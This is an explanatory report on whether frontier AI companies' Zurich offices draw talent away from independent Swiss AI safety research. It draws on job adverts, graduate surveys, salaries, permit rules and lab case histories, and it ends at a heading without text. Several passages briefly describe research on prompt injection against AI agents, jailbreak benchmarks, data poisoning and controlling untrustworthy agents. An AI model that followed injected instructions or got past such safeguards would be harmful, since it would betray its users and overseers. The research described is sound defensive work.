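Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement. Its main team working on severe harms is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In early 2025 Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, published a hiring post that offered most of the jobs in San Francisco, Mountain View, London or perhaps New York. In July 2026 *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) listed San Francisco, Mountain View and New York, and the company posted a London version the next day. Staff would study interpretability, look for alignment failures and develop ways to control AI agents that might not be trustworthy. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) also advertised a job in London, covering dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks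 and biological weapons.

The Gemini Safety team isn't based only in Zurich. In June 2026 Google DeepMind advertised one of the team's more senior positions as based in Mountain View or London (*Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, 2026).

The Zurich offices all specialise in multimodal models, but OpenAI and Microsoft have advertised multimodal safety jobs in the United States. OpenAI announced its Zurich office as a multimodal research site, while its *Researcher, Multimodal Safety* job is in San Francisco. Microsoft builds multimodal models in Zurich and advertised its multimodal safety post, *Member of Technical Staff*, in Mountain View and Redmond. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, the Gemini Safety scientist in Zurich would work on images, video and sound.

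The Zurich offices don't seem to offer alignment research jobs, so the usual argument for the offices, that they let talented people stay in Switzerland, hardly applies to someone who wants to do that research at a frontier company. It does apply to people who train image models and, to some extent, to people who make Gemini safer.

Some exceptions might not appear in any advertisement. Anthropic expects staff to spend only a quarter of their time in one of its offices, so a member of the London alignment team could plausibly live in Zurich. Companies also recruit without advertising. OpenAI presumably approached the three founders of its Zurich office directly, and existing employees can change teams without outsiders noticing. Some advertisements don't show a city, such as one on Google DeepMind's job board in April 2026 for a research scientist to work on the safety and alignment of humanoid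 robots. OpenAI's vacancy list doesn't show cities either, although in June 2026 OpenAI gave San Francisco as the location of several safety engineering posts.

The Zurich offices may well have a few safety researchers. A large team is much less likely, because it would need regular recruitment and a manager, and its members would probably talk about it.

The present arrangement may not be permanent. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its cybersecurity training job only in San Francisco and New York, but by September it was advertising essentially the same job in Zurich. With 150 desks, the Zurich office could also house an alignment team if Anthropic decided to put one there.

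### Safety papers from the companies

Safety researchers in Zurich whose jobs were never advertised are hard to find through company papers, because the title page usually gives an author's employer but not the city. The 2020 Vision Transformer paper, for example, lists Houlsby and OpenAI's three Zurich founders as members of Google's Brain team. Its acknowledgements list Berlin, Zurich and Amsterdam as the places where the work was done, but not who worked where. Authors could be matched to their LinkedIn profiles, but people move, and co-authors often work in different countries. There doesn't seem to be a published count of safety papers by the companies' Zurich staff.

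*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a way to stop malicious text in an email or web page from taking over an AI agent that reads it. The ETH affiliation places part of the work in Zurich, but it doesn't establish that Google's Zurich office did the rest.

Research on the companies as a whole better shows what their safety papers are about. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, or about one in eight. They compared the output of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities.

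The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, addictive features and copyright. They want the companies to give outside researchers more data on how people use the models, since outsiders can't study most of these problems without it.

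The sample covers the companies worldwide, so it can't show what happens in Zurich. It also includes reliability and bias, which makes it broader than safety research as defined here. Its results don't match the job advertisements well. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies publish more about alignment, for which they advertise no jobs in Zurich, and less about bias, which is part of the Gemini Safety team's work there. This may be because product teams do a lot of work on fairness and misuse but rarely write papers about it. If so, a count of papers would underestimate how much safety work happens in Zurich, but would still be a fair measure of how much of it outsiders can use.

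Shah has the same difficulty comparing the companies' safety teams. By Shah's rough count, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, although Anthropic probably had a substantially larger team. OpenAI published fewer. Shah thinks this reflects well on Google DeepMind's productivity, but concedes that a proper comparison would also have to account for unpublished work and the quality of the papers.

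### Whether capabilities teams help safety anyway

People who join a capabilities team in Zurich may still help safety later. Someone who has trained frontier models knows things that universities can't easily teach, because they can't afford to train such models. Google DeepMind prefers applicants for its AGI safety jobs who have experience training large models, and its Gemini Safety team requires post-training experience but treats safety experience as optional. A few years in Anthropic's or Microsoft's Zurich office would therefore be good preparation for a safety job, though often one in another country.

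Staff inside a company may also influence how it behaves. Shah argues that Google DeepMind is among the likeliest places to develop AGI, so someone has to implement safety measures there. Shah also argues that a policy adopted by Google can affect what governments expect of everyone else. Company researchers can also run experiments that need the newest models and huge amounts of computing power. Shah was recruiting at the time, and admits that not everyone with influence at Google takes AGI safety seriously and that more urgent work can take priority.

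This is a good argument for having safety researchers inside frontier companies, but a weaker one for having more capabilities researchers there. An engineer who prepares image data in Zurich may care a lot about safety, but usually has no authority to decide whether a model is safe to release. Their work also makes the next model more capable, which gives the safety teams more risks to address.

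The benefit from Shah's team is easier to measure. In about a year, roughly ten of its members supervised some 50 outside researchers, who produced around 25 papers. Some of this work took place through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors. That is a lot for ten people, and a similar group in Zurich could make a noticeable difference to ETH and EPFL. But Shah's team doesn't advertise posts in Zurich, and Swiss students can apply to work with its mentors whether or not Google has an office there.

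Critics reply that company staff, however good their intentions, don't produce independent work, because their employer chooses what they may publish and has an interest in the result. Someone on the Gemini Safety team may know more about Gemini's weaknesses than anyone at ETH but, as a company employee, can't easily tell the Swiss government about them.

The reply is strongest for people who would otherwise have done independent safety research. Many people who build multimodal models in Zurich probably wouldn't have done that. They come from computer vision and large-scale machine learning, and without Anthropic or OpenAI they might have stayed at Google or joined Apple. The Gemini Safety and Copilot posts compete more directly with university safety groups, because the posts suit people who already know how to attack, test and defend models. Shah calls people "by far our biggest resource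 bottleneck", so Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wants those same people too, and hiring them would generally take them out of Switzerland.

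## Where ETH and EPFL graduates go, from university records and pay

The NZZ found no exact figures on how many ETH and EPFL graduates move to big technology companies, so the most direct evidence is an observation by Andreas Krause, head of the ETH AI Center. According to Netzwoche, Krause told the NZZ in October 2026 that a large part of the centre's graduates go to such companies, and called this a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty.

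Krause is in a good position to know, since people who run a research centre usually hear where its members went next. Krause also has conflicting interests, because a publicly funded centre can gain from public worry about losing talent, but this one also takes money from Google. The observation is therefore credible but vague. A "large part" could be a third or three quarters. It includes people who took jobs in Zurich as well as those who moved to California, and "big technology companies" includes firms that don't build frontier models. The centre also promotes work with industry, so its graduates may be keener on company jobs than other ETH graduates in machine learning.

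### What the graduate surveys show

The best official source is a survey by the Federal Statistical Office (BFS). The office questions everyone who earned a degree from a Swiss university in an even-numbered year, about one year after graduation and again after about five.

*Die erste Stelle nach dem Studium* (Diem and Bucher, 2023) uses this survey to describe the first jobs of computer science graduates from the class of 2020. The sample included 473 master's graduates, 39% of them from ETH and 21% from EPFL. Private service companies employed 66% of the graduates, universities 23%, manufacturing 4% and public administration 4%.

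"Private services" is a broad category that presumably includes Google, but also banks, consultancies and small start-ups. The university figure is hard to interpret too, because Swiss universities employ their doctoral students. Many of the 23% were probably starting a doctorate, and some will have since left for a company.

Several years before OpenAI or Anthropic came to Zurich, about one computer science graduate in 25 took a first job in public administration. The new offices can't have caused this low share, and they could hardly make it much smaller.

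Most of the Swiss data covers graduates who entered the job market before the new offices opened. The class of 2020 found its first jobs while Google was the main frontier employer in the city. EPFL (2024), which surveyed the class of 2022, also predates the offices in this sense, though it is more detailed than most sources because it reports the main results separately for each doctoral school. The KOF Swiss Economic Institute at ETH published *Job Situation of ETH Alumni* (2020) earlier still. KOF planned to combine its survey with data from kununu, a website where employees rate their employers, which might one day link ETH careers to particular companies.

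The class of 2024 is the first in the federal survey that could include graduates whose first jobs were at the OpenAI or Anthropic offices. The effect on the results would be tiny, because the two offices employed very few people in 2025. The five-year follow-up of the same class, due around 2029, should be much more useful. It could show whether graduates who started in private companies had moved back to universities or into government, which the first survey can't show for any class.

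Older EPFL surveys give a rough baseline for emigration. 23% of master's graduates from the class of 2015 left Switzerland, and EPFL noted that the rate had been high for four years in a row. A clearly lower share among AI graduates after 2025 would support the argument that the offices keep people in the country. Most of the EPFL doctoral graduates working abroad had become university researchers, so many of those who left Switzerland stayed in independent research.

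EPFL Alumni reports in a leaflet that more than 70% of the alumni who answered its survey work in Switzerland. The other main destinations are France, the United States, Germany, Britain and Canada. The Swiss share fits reasonably well with the emigration figure for 2015, but the survey covers alumni of all fields and ages, and those who have moved abroad may be less likely to answer.

Looking only at computer science graduates would also miss many people who work on AI. According to EPFL's *Basic science research is also a source of new talent for society*, about 390 scientists who trained there between 2016 and 2020 work in digital jobs such as software engineering and data science. Half have a degree in computer science or electrical engineering, and the others come from fields such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. Only 40% work for IT companies, and many of the rest are in manufacturing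 and banking, so a graduate who leaves academia for a technical job has many possible employers besides Google.

Some laboratories publish lists of former members that name people and their employers, which the surveys do not. But whoever writes a list decides whom to include. EPFL Alumni's *Meet 15 graduates from the Doctoral Program in Computer and Communication Sciences* (2025) opens with a professor in Austria, a senior research engineer at Google in Switzerland, and assistant professors in the Netherlands and Egypt. EPFL chose the fifteen to show a variety of careers, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of its computer science doctoral graduates become professors abroad.

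A complete list of graduates from a safety laboratory would be more useful than any of these surveys, even if it had only twenty names. It would show each person's research topic and next employer, so readers could tell who joined a capabilities team and who kept doing safety work.

### Does Switzerland have the world's highest density of AI experts?

Netzwoche, citing the NZZ, reports that Switzerland has the world's highest density of AI experts with a top education, and credits ETH and EPFL. The claim probably comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which ranks Switzerland first, with 110.5 "top AI authors and inventors" per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025.

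The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by visible output such as research papers, datasets and new models. This method would count someone who trains models at Google in Zurich and publishes papers, but might miss an excellent engineer who publishes nothing. The data exclude China and cover only some other countries. Most people in the Swiss total are probably authors rather than inventors, since Switzerland received only 0.21 AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024, or about 19 nationwide.

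The wording changed as the figure spread. The summary page for the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), calls these people "AI researchers and developers". "Developers" suggests a much larger group than people credited with papers, patents or models. About a week into the news coverage, GGBA, which promotes western Switzerland to foreign companies, repeated the phrase in *Switzerland tops the 2026 Stanford AI Index for AI talent density* (2026). By October the NZZ was writing about "experts with a top education", although it may also have had another source.

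The figures support the newspaper's version fairly well. According to Stanford HAI, 43.6% of the Swiss group have a doctorate, a smaller share than in Britain or Australia. But Switzerland has so many authors and inventors per head that it still has the most with doctorates relative to its population. Multiplying the doctorate share by the number of authors and inventors per head gives about 48 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with about 39 for Singapore and fewer than 30 for every other country in the ranking.

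Switzerland's lead in the overall ranking is much smaller. Singapore has 109.5 authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, which puts it behind by the equivalent of about 85 authors and inventors in Switzerland. One large company could close or double that gap by moving a research team.

Country rankings change with the definition of AI talent. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European technology policy think tank Interface, puts Switzerland at 3.25 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants in September 2025. That is nearly three times the Stanford density, but behind Singapore at 6.94 and Ireland at 4.19. Interface used a language model to sort professional profiles collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Its broad definition includes software and data professionals, as well as people in other fields who have shown an interest in AI. The model sorted 80 of 100 test profiles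 correctly, which is acceptable for comparing countries but poor for identifying individuals.

Greater Zurich Area (2026) advertises Zurich as second in Europe for its density of AI engineers and third for their number. This is consistent with Switzerland ranking first for AI authors per head, since that ranking compares countries and counts authors, but neither ranking measures safety talent.

These rankings count where people are now, so they don't show that ETH and EPFL trained them. Interface found that only 35.8% of AI professionals in Switzerland had taken their first university degree there. This understates the universities' contribution, because a German who came to ETH for a doctorate counts as trained in Germany. But part of Switzerland's well-known density of AI talent must come from experienced people whom Google and others brought in from abroad. The density figure also includes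 Google's researchers, so it makes little sense to use it as evidence of what Switzerland is losing to Google.

### Whether AI workers are leaving the country

The international data don't show Switzerland losing AI workers overall. Stanford HAI puts Switzerland's net flow of AI authors and inventors at 0.25 in 2025, as a twelve-month rolling average, so arrivals and departures almost cancelled out. On the same measure, the United States had a net inflow of 26 and India a net outflow of 16.9. Another part of the same Stanford AI Index ranks Switzerland fifth in the world for net AI talent migration, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*. The two results probably differ because they cover different groups of people.

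The share of Switzerland's AI professionals with a Swiss degree also rose, from 32.7% in April 2024 to 35.8% in September 2025. Interface suggests that investment in education and better retention may explain such increases in several European countries, but that immigration and visa policy can also change the figures. If fewer foreigners arrive, the domestic share rises even if no more graduates stay.

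The new offices can't explain much of the increase. Interface's density figure implies about 29,000 AI professionals in Switzerland, so a rise of 3.1 percentage points would be roughly 900 people if the total stayed the same. Anthropic had about 20 AI developers in Zurich more than a year later.

So there is little support for the claim that Switzerland is running out of AI workers, but the data can't rule out a more specific loss. If 100 ETH doctoral graduates left for California and 100 engineers arrived from Paris, the net flow would be zero. A move from an ETH laboratory to Google's Zurich office doesn't appear in migration data.

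### What the companies pay

Anthropic advertised salaries of 280,000 to 680,000 francs for AI engineers and researchers in Zurich in spring 2026. Benn, in the newspaper Blick, compares this with the average for an AI engineer in Switzerland, which is about 113,600 francs according to the job portal Swissdevjobs. Anthropic was hiring for similar roles again in November, but its newer advertisements give no salary.

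Benn's headline comparison, that Anthropic pays up to six times the Swiss average, is between the top of one company's salary range and the average for a whole occupation. The bottom of the range is about two and a half times that average, and a new graduate would more likely start near there. Employees may also receive shares, which could be worth a great deal at a company that has just gone public.

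Academic pay is a fairer comparison for the dispute over independent research. A doctoral student at ETH earns very roughly 50,000 to 80,000 francs a year, a postdoctoral researcher around 100,000 and a full professor between 200,000 and 300,000, though these are not ETH's official rates. Someone who finishes a doctorate and joins Anthropic could therefore start on about a full professor's salary. They would earn at least half a million francs more than a postdoc over three years.

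The average AI engineer in an ordinary industry job earns 113,600 francs, only a little more than a postdoc, so a researcher who likes academic freedom gives up little money by staying in academia. A postdoc who turned down an extra 14,000 francs a year from a bank might well accept an extra 180,000 from Anthropic.

This is one of the critics' better arguments. It suggests that frontier companies can recruit people whom Swiss industry could never have drawn away from research. It matters especially for safety because the Zurich jobs are mostly in capabilities. A doctoral student who has spent four years finding weaknesses in language models could get an offer at this level to help build more capable ones.

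Supporters can answer that the Zurich office didn't create the temptation. In New York, Anthropic offers a developer without management duties the equivalent of 254,000 to 321,000 francs, according to Benn. The bottom of the Zurich range falls within that, so a graduate can get an American salary without leaving Switzerland. Without the Zurich office, they could still get one by emigrating, but they would have to find a visa, leave friends and perhaps ask a partner to give up a job. The office therefore most affects people who want the money or the work, but not enough to emigrate. Nobody has published how many such people there are.

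### Work permits for graduates from outside Europe

Citizens of the European Union and the other EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) can generally take a job in Switzerland fairly easily. Graduates from India, China or the United States face stricter rules, and their first job after graduating may determine whether they stay.

Graduates from outside Europe have six months after finishing a doctorate to find work, according to EPIC Guide's *Looking for a job*, an informal guide for doctoral students. It advises them to start looking before they graduate and recommends internships, which often lead to job offers. EPFL believes the time limit affects how attractive it is to students from outside Europe.

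The employer then has to apply for a permit. Under the federal law on foreign nationals, an employer hiring from outside the EU and EFTA normally has to show that it found no suitable candidate in Switzerland or those countries. The law waives this test for graduates of Swiss universities when their work is of high academic or economic interest, as AI research should usually be. The pay must be customary for the job and the place. The federal government also limits the number of permits each year.

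These rules apply to both Google and a two-person non-profit, but Google can meet them more easily. A large company can offer an internship in the third year of a doctorate and a job before the thesis defence. It has staff or lawyers who have applied for such permits many times, and its pay is well above any customary level. If the permits run out in November, it can employ the person in London for a few months.

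A small safety organisation may depend on a grant that arrives more than six months after a candidate graduates. It may also have no experience applying for permits and have trouble paying a Zurich salary. Starting a new organisation within six months of a doctorate is even harder, because the founder needs both money and permission to work. The permit rules therefore probably push some non-European graduates towards big employers when they would have liked to found or join a small group.

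ETH and EPFL are also big employers with plenty of experience hiring foreigners, and a professor can often arrange a postdoc position quickly. So the rules disadvantage small groups more than universities. The rules' total effect is uncertain because the share of AI graduates who need such a permit isn't known. Most of EPFL's doctoral candidates are foreign, but many come from EU countries.

The permit rules also strengthen the argument that the offices help keep graduates in Switzerland. A graduate from Bangalore who can't find a Swiss employer in time has to leave, whereas a graduate from Munich can stay and keep looking. The Zurich offices add several employers able and willing to deal with the permit, so they probably keep a larger share of non-European graduates in the country than of European ones.

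### The counterfactual sum

The effect of frontier AI companies' Zurich offices on independent Swiss research depends heavily on where their recruits would otherwise have worked. Suppose, as an invented example, that the offices hire 60 graduates over a few years. Without the offices, 40 of them would have joined the same companies abroad, 15 would have taken other industry jobs and 5 would have done independent research in Switzerland. Independent Swiss research therefore loses 5 people, although a newspaper could truthfully report that 60 had gone to Big Tech. If 3 of the 5 later return, the lasting loss is 2.

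Now suppose that 20 of the 60 would have done independent research in Switzerland, and only 25 would have gone abroad.

| Invented example | If 5 would have done independent research | If 20 would have done independent research |
|---|---|---|
| Would have joined the same companies abroad | 40 | 25 |
| Would have worked elsewhere in industry | 15 | 15 |
| Loss to independent Swiss research if nobody returns | 5 | 20 |
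| Loss if 3 people return | 2 | 17 |
| Loss if three in five return | 2 | 8 |

The companies hire the same 60 people in both cases, so counting graduates at Google or Anthropic could not distinguish the cases. The offices keep 40 people in Switzerland in one case and 25 in the other.

Even when people return, independent research has lost the work they would have done in the meantime. If the 3 people in the first case come back after three years, it loses 9 years of their work and 20 years from the 2 who stay away, or 29 years in total over a decade. Those who return may be better researchers for having worked on frontier models, which could make up for some of the loss.

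The offices could also bring in people who would never otherwise have done independent research in Switzerland. In the first case, they would offset the lasting loss if 2 of the 40 who would have gone abroad, only one in 20, later left their company for an ETH laboratory or a Swiss non-profit. In the second case, even if three in five of the lost researchers returned, 8 of the 25, or nearly one in three, would have to do the same. The offices could plausibly break even in the first case, but it would take a lot of optimism to expect that in the second.

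The real number is unknown, but the surveys allow a rough estimate. About two thirds of EPFL doctoral graduates work in industry, so if the companies' 60 recruits were typical of them, about 20 would have worked outside it. Some of those 20 would have gone to universities abroad, as many in the class of 2015 did, and others to hospitals, schools or government. Computer scientists also have better options in industry than most graduates, and people who apply to OpenAI are presumably more interested in company work than people who don't. The number for all the offices therefore seems likely to be closer to 5 than to 20.

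The number could be higher for particular jobs, such as those on Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety team. The salaries also raise it if they attract researchers who had already decided against an ordinary industry job.

Only some of the people in this calculation would have worked on safety. If one in five independent AI researchers did, the loss before anyone returned would be one safety researcher in the first case and four in the second, which could be most of a small laboratory.

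The sum also doesn't account for replacement hires, who often fill independent research jobs when the preferred candidates join companies. If ETH has money for ten postdocs and its first choice for one position goes to Anthropic, it can usually hire someone else and still have ten. The loss is the difference between the first choice and the replacement, which may be small when many good people apply. It is likely to be larger in safety research, where fewer people have the right training, and largest when the missing person would have raised the money and started the group.

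## What Swiss safety labs and start-ups gain and lose, from case histories

Florian Tramèr, who came to ETH after a year in Google's Zurich office, would have been hard for the university to replace. According to his CV, he started an AI security lab there in 2022 and had eight doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher by January 2026. One of the doctoral students has since joined Anthropic.

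Case histories show how people and money move between the companies and independent research, which counts of desks and graduates can't. Public records are good enough to trace, at least in part, six organisations that work on making AI systems more secure or reliable: Tramèr's laboratory, Nicolas Flammarion's group at EPFL, and the start-ups Invariant Labs, Lakera, LatticeFlow and AI Sequrity. Their members have moved in several directions. The selection is biased, because people whose careers are going well are more likely to keep an up-to-date web page.

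### Tramèr's laboratory at ETH

Tramèr's group is the Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab. Its members often design attacks that show how badly machine-learning systems can behave, in order to make them safer, according to the lab's GitHub page. They also publish their code. One of their tools, AgentDojo, tests whether an AI agent can resist prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions in the text it reads. Outsiders can use AgentDojo to test many models, so it is safety research rather than product safety work. It won first prize in SafeBench, a competition for safety tests.

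Tramèr studied at EPFL, left for a doctorate at Stanford in 2016, and returned to Switzerland in 2021 as a visiting faculty member at Google Brain in Zurich. Tramèr became a professor at ETH in 2022. The case is a strong example for supporters of the offices, because a company office gave a Swiss-trained researcher a first position back in the country. Switzerland had also paid for part of Tramèr's time at Stanford, through a fellowship from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research.

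But companies usually give the title of visiting faculty to people who have a university post or are about to start one. ETH had probably already hired Tramèr. If so, the year at Google was useful to him but was not why he returned. It was also about three years before OpenAI and Anthropic came to Zurich.

For Tramèr, the laboratory's head, the year at Google went together with lasting joint work. Andreas Terzis, who hosted him there, co-wrote at least five conference papers with him between 2022 and 2026. Tramèr's most frequent co-author from the companies is Nicholas Carlini, who worked at Google until 2025. Carlini co-wrote half of the conference papers that Tramèr's CV lists from 2024 to April 2026 (14 of 28).

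### A joint paper with Google DeepMind

A paper on copied text shows what each side can contribute to such a project. Language models memorise parts of the text they learn from, and earlier research had shown that an attacker could make them repeat long passages. OpenAI had replied that such attacks break its rules and that models rarely repeat text otherwise. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models also copy text when people make ordinary requests. If they do, users may publish someone else's words without knowing it.

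The team put together 3,696 requests for 15 kinds of writing, such as a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on setting up a web server. They gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. None of these companies discloses its training data, so the team searched for matches to the models' answers in 10 terabytes of public web text from before March 2022.

They treated a passage as copied if at least 50 consecutive characters appeared exactly in that collection, not counting any words from the user's request. The overlap rate is the share of a model's answer made up of such passages. For example, a 1,000-character letter with matching passages of 60 and 90 characters would have an overlap rate of 15%.

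Average overlap ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The team found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations with somewhat older models. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing. Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and 0.01% contained a match of 1,000, but Claude 3 Opus once reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

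Some matches are bound to be chance, since many people have written "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". To account for this, the team asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after each model's training ended, and found that the overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. They also examined texts that people had written for similar tasks, and found no overlap in the median person's text.

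Film reviews were an exception, with an average overlap of over 7% for human writers. Of the 135 human reviews with the most overlap, the team found that 101 were copied from older reviews on the same site and 21 from other websites. A few people had plagiarised heavily, but most had copied nothing.

Telling the models not to copy cut the average rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 models from around 16% to around 6%, but models still sometimes reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters.

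The research is at the edge of safety research as defined here. Copying a web-server tutorial is mainly a copyright problem, although the same weakness can also expose personal information. The method is still a good example of independent checking, since it tested a company's claim about its own product and found it too optimistic.

Four of the six authors were at ETH, including Michael Aerni and Javier Rando, the two doctoral students who share first authorship. Carlini was at Google DeepMind, and Daphne Ippolito was at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Aerni and colleagues don't say who did what, but first authors usually do most of the experiments.

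Swiss public bodies paid for much of the labour. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded Aerni, and armasuisse, the federal defence procurement office, funded Edoardo Debenedetti, another of the doctoral students. The ETH AI Center funded Rando. Google gave cloud-computing credits and OpenAI gave research credits. These credits matter because running thousands of requests through commercial models is so expensive that the team tested their defences on only some of the requests.

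Google's model, Gemini, did best in a paper with two Google co-authors, which might make a critic suspicious. The result may instead reflect how the team handled errors. Gemini sometimes returned an error instead of an answer when it detected that it was reciting existing text, and the team removed errors from their data. This could have excluded some of Gemini's worst copying from the count. Other researchers can check, because the team published its code and most of its data.

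Nothing in the paper indicates that Carlini or Ippolito was based in Zurich, so ETH researchers might well have written it with Google even if Google had no Swiss office. The papers with Terzis are better evidence for the value of a nearby office.

### A partner who changed companies

Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), Carlini calls the original job at Google Brain "a dream job" and the best place to do research in an open environment, but writes that a lot had changed in seven years, above all the merger of Brain into DeepMind. Willison (2025) attributes the move partly to friction over publishing research after the merger.

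University laboratories run this risk when they work with companies, because a company can suddenly change its publishing rules and a professor who relies on co-authors there has no say. Tramèr's laboratory was lucky that its main partner moved to another company that allowed the joint work to continue. Later in 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti, Tramèr and others published a paper on how language models could make cyberattacks more profitable.

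It also suggests that the connection was with Carlini rather than Google. An office can help people meet, but researchers who already know each other can work together from anywhere.

### Where Tramèr's students went

Only two of the eight doctoral students on Tramèr's list seem to have taken jobs outside ETH by early 2026. The laboratory was less than four years old when Tramèr wrote the CV, so most of the others had not had time to finish their doctorates. The list covers current members, so it would omit anyone who had left completely.

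Rando, the student who went to Anthropic, is working there as a safety researcher while finishing the ETH doctorate, according to Rando's web page. The job is to identify new kinds of threats from language models. Topics include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data, and large-scale searches for a model's weaknesses. Rando had already written about poisoning at ETH, and in 2024 listed large-scale testing as a main interest. Rando therefore took much the same research to a company that has far larger models to test.

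Switzerland has lost some independent capacity. Rando can no longer decide alone which weaknesses of Claude to publish, and the ETH AI Center fellowship paid for the doctorate of someone who now works for Anthropic. But safety research as a whole may have gained, because a person who understands poisoning can probably do more to prevent it inside a company that trains frontier models than by writing papers about it.

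It is also doubtful whether the Zurich office had anything to do with the move. Rando's page gives no city, and Anthropic has advertised its safety research jobs elsewhere. Anthropic would probably have wanted to hire Rando even without a Swiss office.

Debenedetti went to a start-up, AI Sequrity, discussed below. During their doctorates, Rando was an intern on Meta's safety and trust team in 2024, and Debenedetti was an intern at Meta and a student researcher at Google. Neither took a first job at a company where they had been an intern. Two people are very little evidence, but their histories don't fit the idea that an internship is mainly a long job interview. The internships may have helped them get other offers.

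Tramèr also mentors people who never enrol at ETH, through the MATS programme, according to MATS's *Florian Tramèr*. If a laboratory head like him left for a company, both this training and the doctoral places could be lost.

### Flammarion's group at EPFL

Nicolas Flammarion works on the theory of machine learning, and only part of the group's research concerns safety. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Nicolas Flammarion*, the aim is to make machine learning easier to understand, more robust and more usable. A robust system keeps working when its input is unusual or someone is trying to fool it.

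The group's best-documented graduate in safety research is Maksym Andriushchenko, who finished a doctorate there in 2024 and won a prize for the best thesis in EPFL's computer science department. Google and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported the doctorate with fellowships. Andriushchenko has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Research Group*. He now leads a research group with several doctoral students at that institute, in southern Germany.

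A company paid for part of Andriushchenko's training but did not end up employing him. He needed a post leading a group, and an institute in Tübingen offered one. His move was brain drain for Switzerland, but he stayed in independent safety research, and the German group may well train several more people. This case is evidence against blaming the American offices for every departure.

Andriushchenko's web page also lists what students did after working with Andriushchenko at EPFL. Seven continued at a university, including Debenedetti, who moved to Tramèr's laboratory at ETH. Four went to Swisscom, Credit Suisse, the AI company InstaDeep and the small Swiss security firm Global ID. None of the eleven went straight to a frontier AI company, but most were doing bachelor's or master's projects, and few people that young get research jobs at OpenAI. The doctoral students among them may still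 join a frontier company later.

Some of the spillovers here are between public universities. Debenedetti and Andriushchenko had worked together on RobustBench, a standard test of how easily someone can fool a machine-learning system. After Debenedetti's move, they joined Flammarion, Tramèr and others to build JailbreakBench, an open test of how easily users can get a language model past its safeguards. Debenedetti's publication list includes both. Switzerland has so few AI safety researchers that one master's student changing universities can connect two laboratories, and losing one person could presumably end that connection.

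### Start-ups and their buyers

Invariant Labs, which works on the security of AI agents, is the start-up closest to Tramèr's laboratory. Tramèr co-founded it in 2024 and advises it, as does Martin Vechev, another ETH computer science professor, according to the company's team page. Two of its founders, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, helped the SPY Lab create AgentDojo. An ETH professor's research thus led to a public test and a private company at about the same time.

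Two of Zurich's best-known AI security start-ups found foreign buyers in 2025. In June, Snyk, a software-security company based in Boston, announced that it had bought Invariant Labs. Three months later, the Israeli security company Check Point announced a deal to buy Lakera, which was founded in 2021 and screens the inputs and outputs of language models. Lakera's founders included former Google and Meta employees.

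Neither buyer trains frontier models, so researchers at both firms still do independent work as defined here. They can test Claude or Gemini without upsetting their employer. But Switzerland can depend less on a start-up with a foreign owner, who can move the team to Boston or Tel Aviv, tell it to stop publishing, or assign it to the owner's products. If Google or Anthropic had been the buyer, the researchers' work would have stopped being independent on the day of the sale.

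AgentDojo remained available to everyone after Snyk's purchase because its code is public. Swiss funders therefore have good reason to care about whether research groups publish their tools, as well as who owns the companies.

The sale of a start-up can also bring a larger employer to Switzerland. Nvidia came to Zurich by buying the Swiss AI start-up Animatico around 2022, according to Swissinfo. Alexander Brunner, a consultant, told Swissinfo that the connection between Swiss and American AI is "symbiotic". Most of Nvidia's new Zurich jobs are in robotics, so the purchase did more for Swiss employment than for safety research.

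Founders may sell partly because Swiss investors offer so little. A Startupticker report from December 2023, quoted by Swissinfo, found that the median investment in a Swiss AI start-up was among the lowest of the countries it compared. Israeli AI companies in the report's main categories had attracted ten times as much money as Swiss ones. Brunner wants large Swiss companies to buy more from local AI firms. An AI security start-up with three Swiss banks as customers would have less need to sell to a foreign owner.

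LatticeFlow is older than Invariant Labs. Greater Zurich Area calls it a home-grown company in robust AI and quotes its chief executive, Petar Tsankov, praising Zurich's research, talent and "flexible spin-off policies". The founders came from ETH, so his remark about spin-offs is informed. In 2024 LatticeFlow and ETH researchers helped release COMPL-AI, a set of tests that measure language models against parts of the European Union's AI Act. Such work is useful to governments as well as customers.

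LatticeFlow was founded in 2020 and Lakera in 2021, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their Zurich offices, so the city could already produce AI security companies without them. Google's older office may have helped by training some of the founders and engineers. Both start-ups now have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for staff, and the salaries that Anthropic advertises must make that harder.

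### AI Sequrity, which closed

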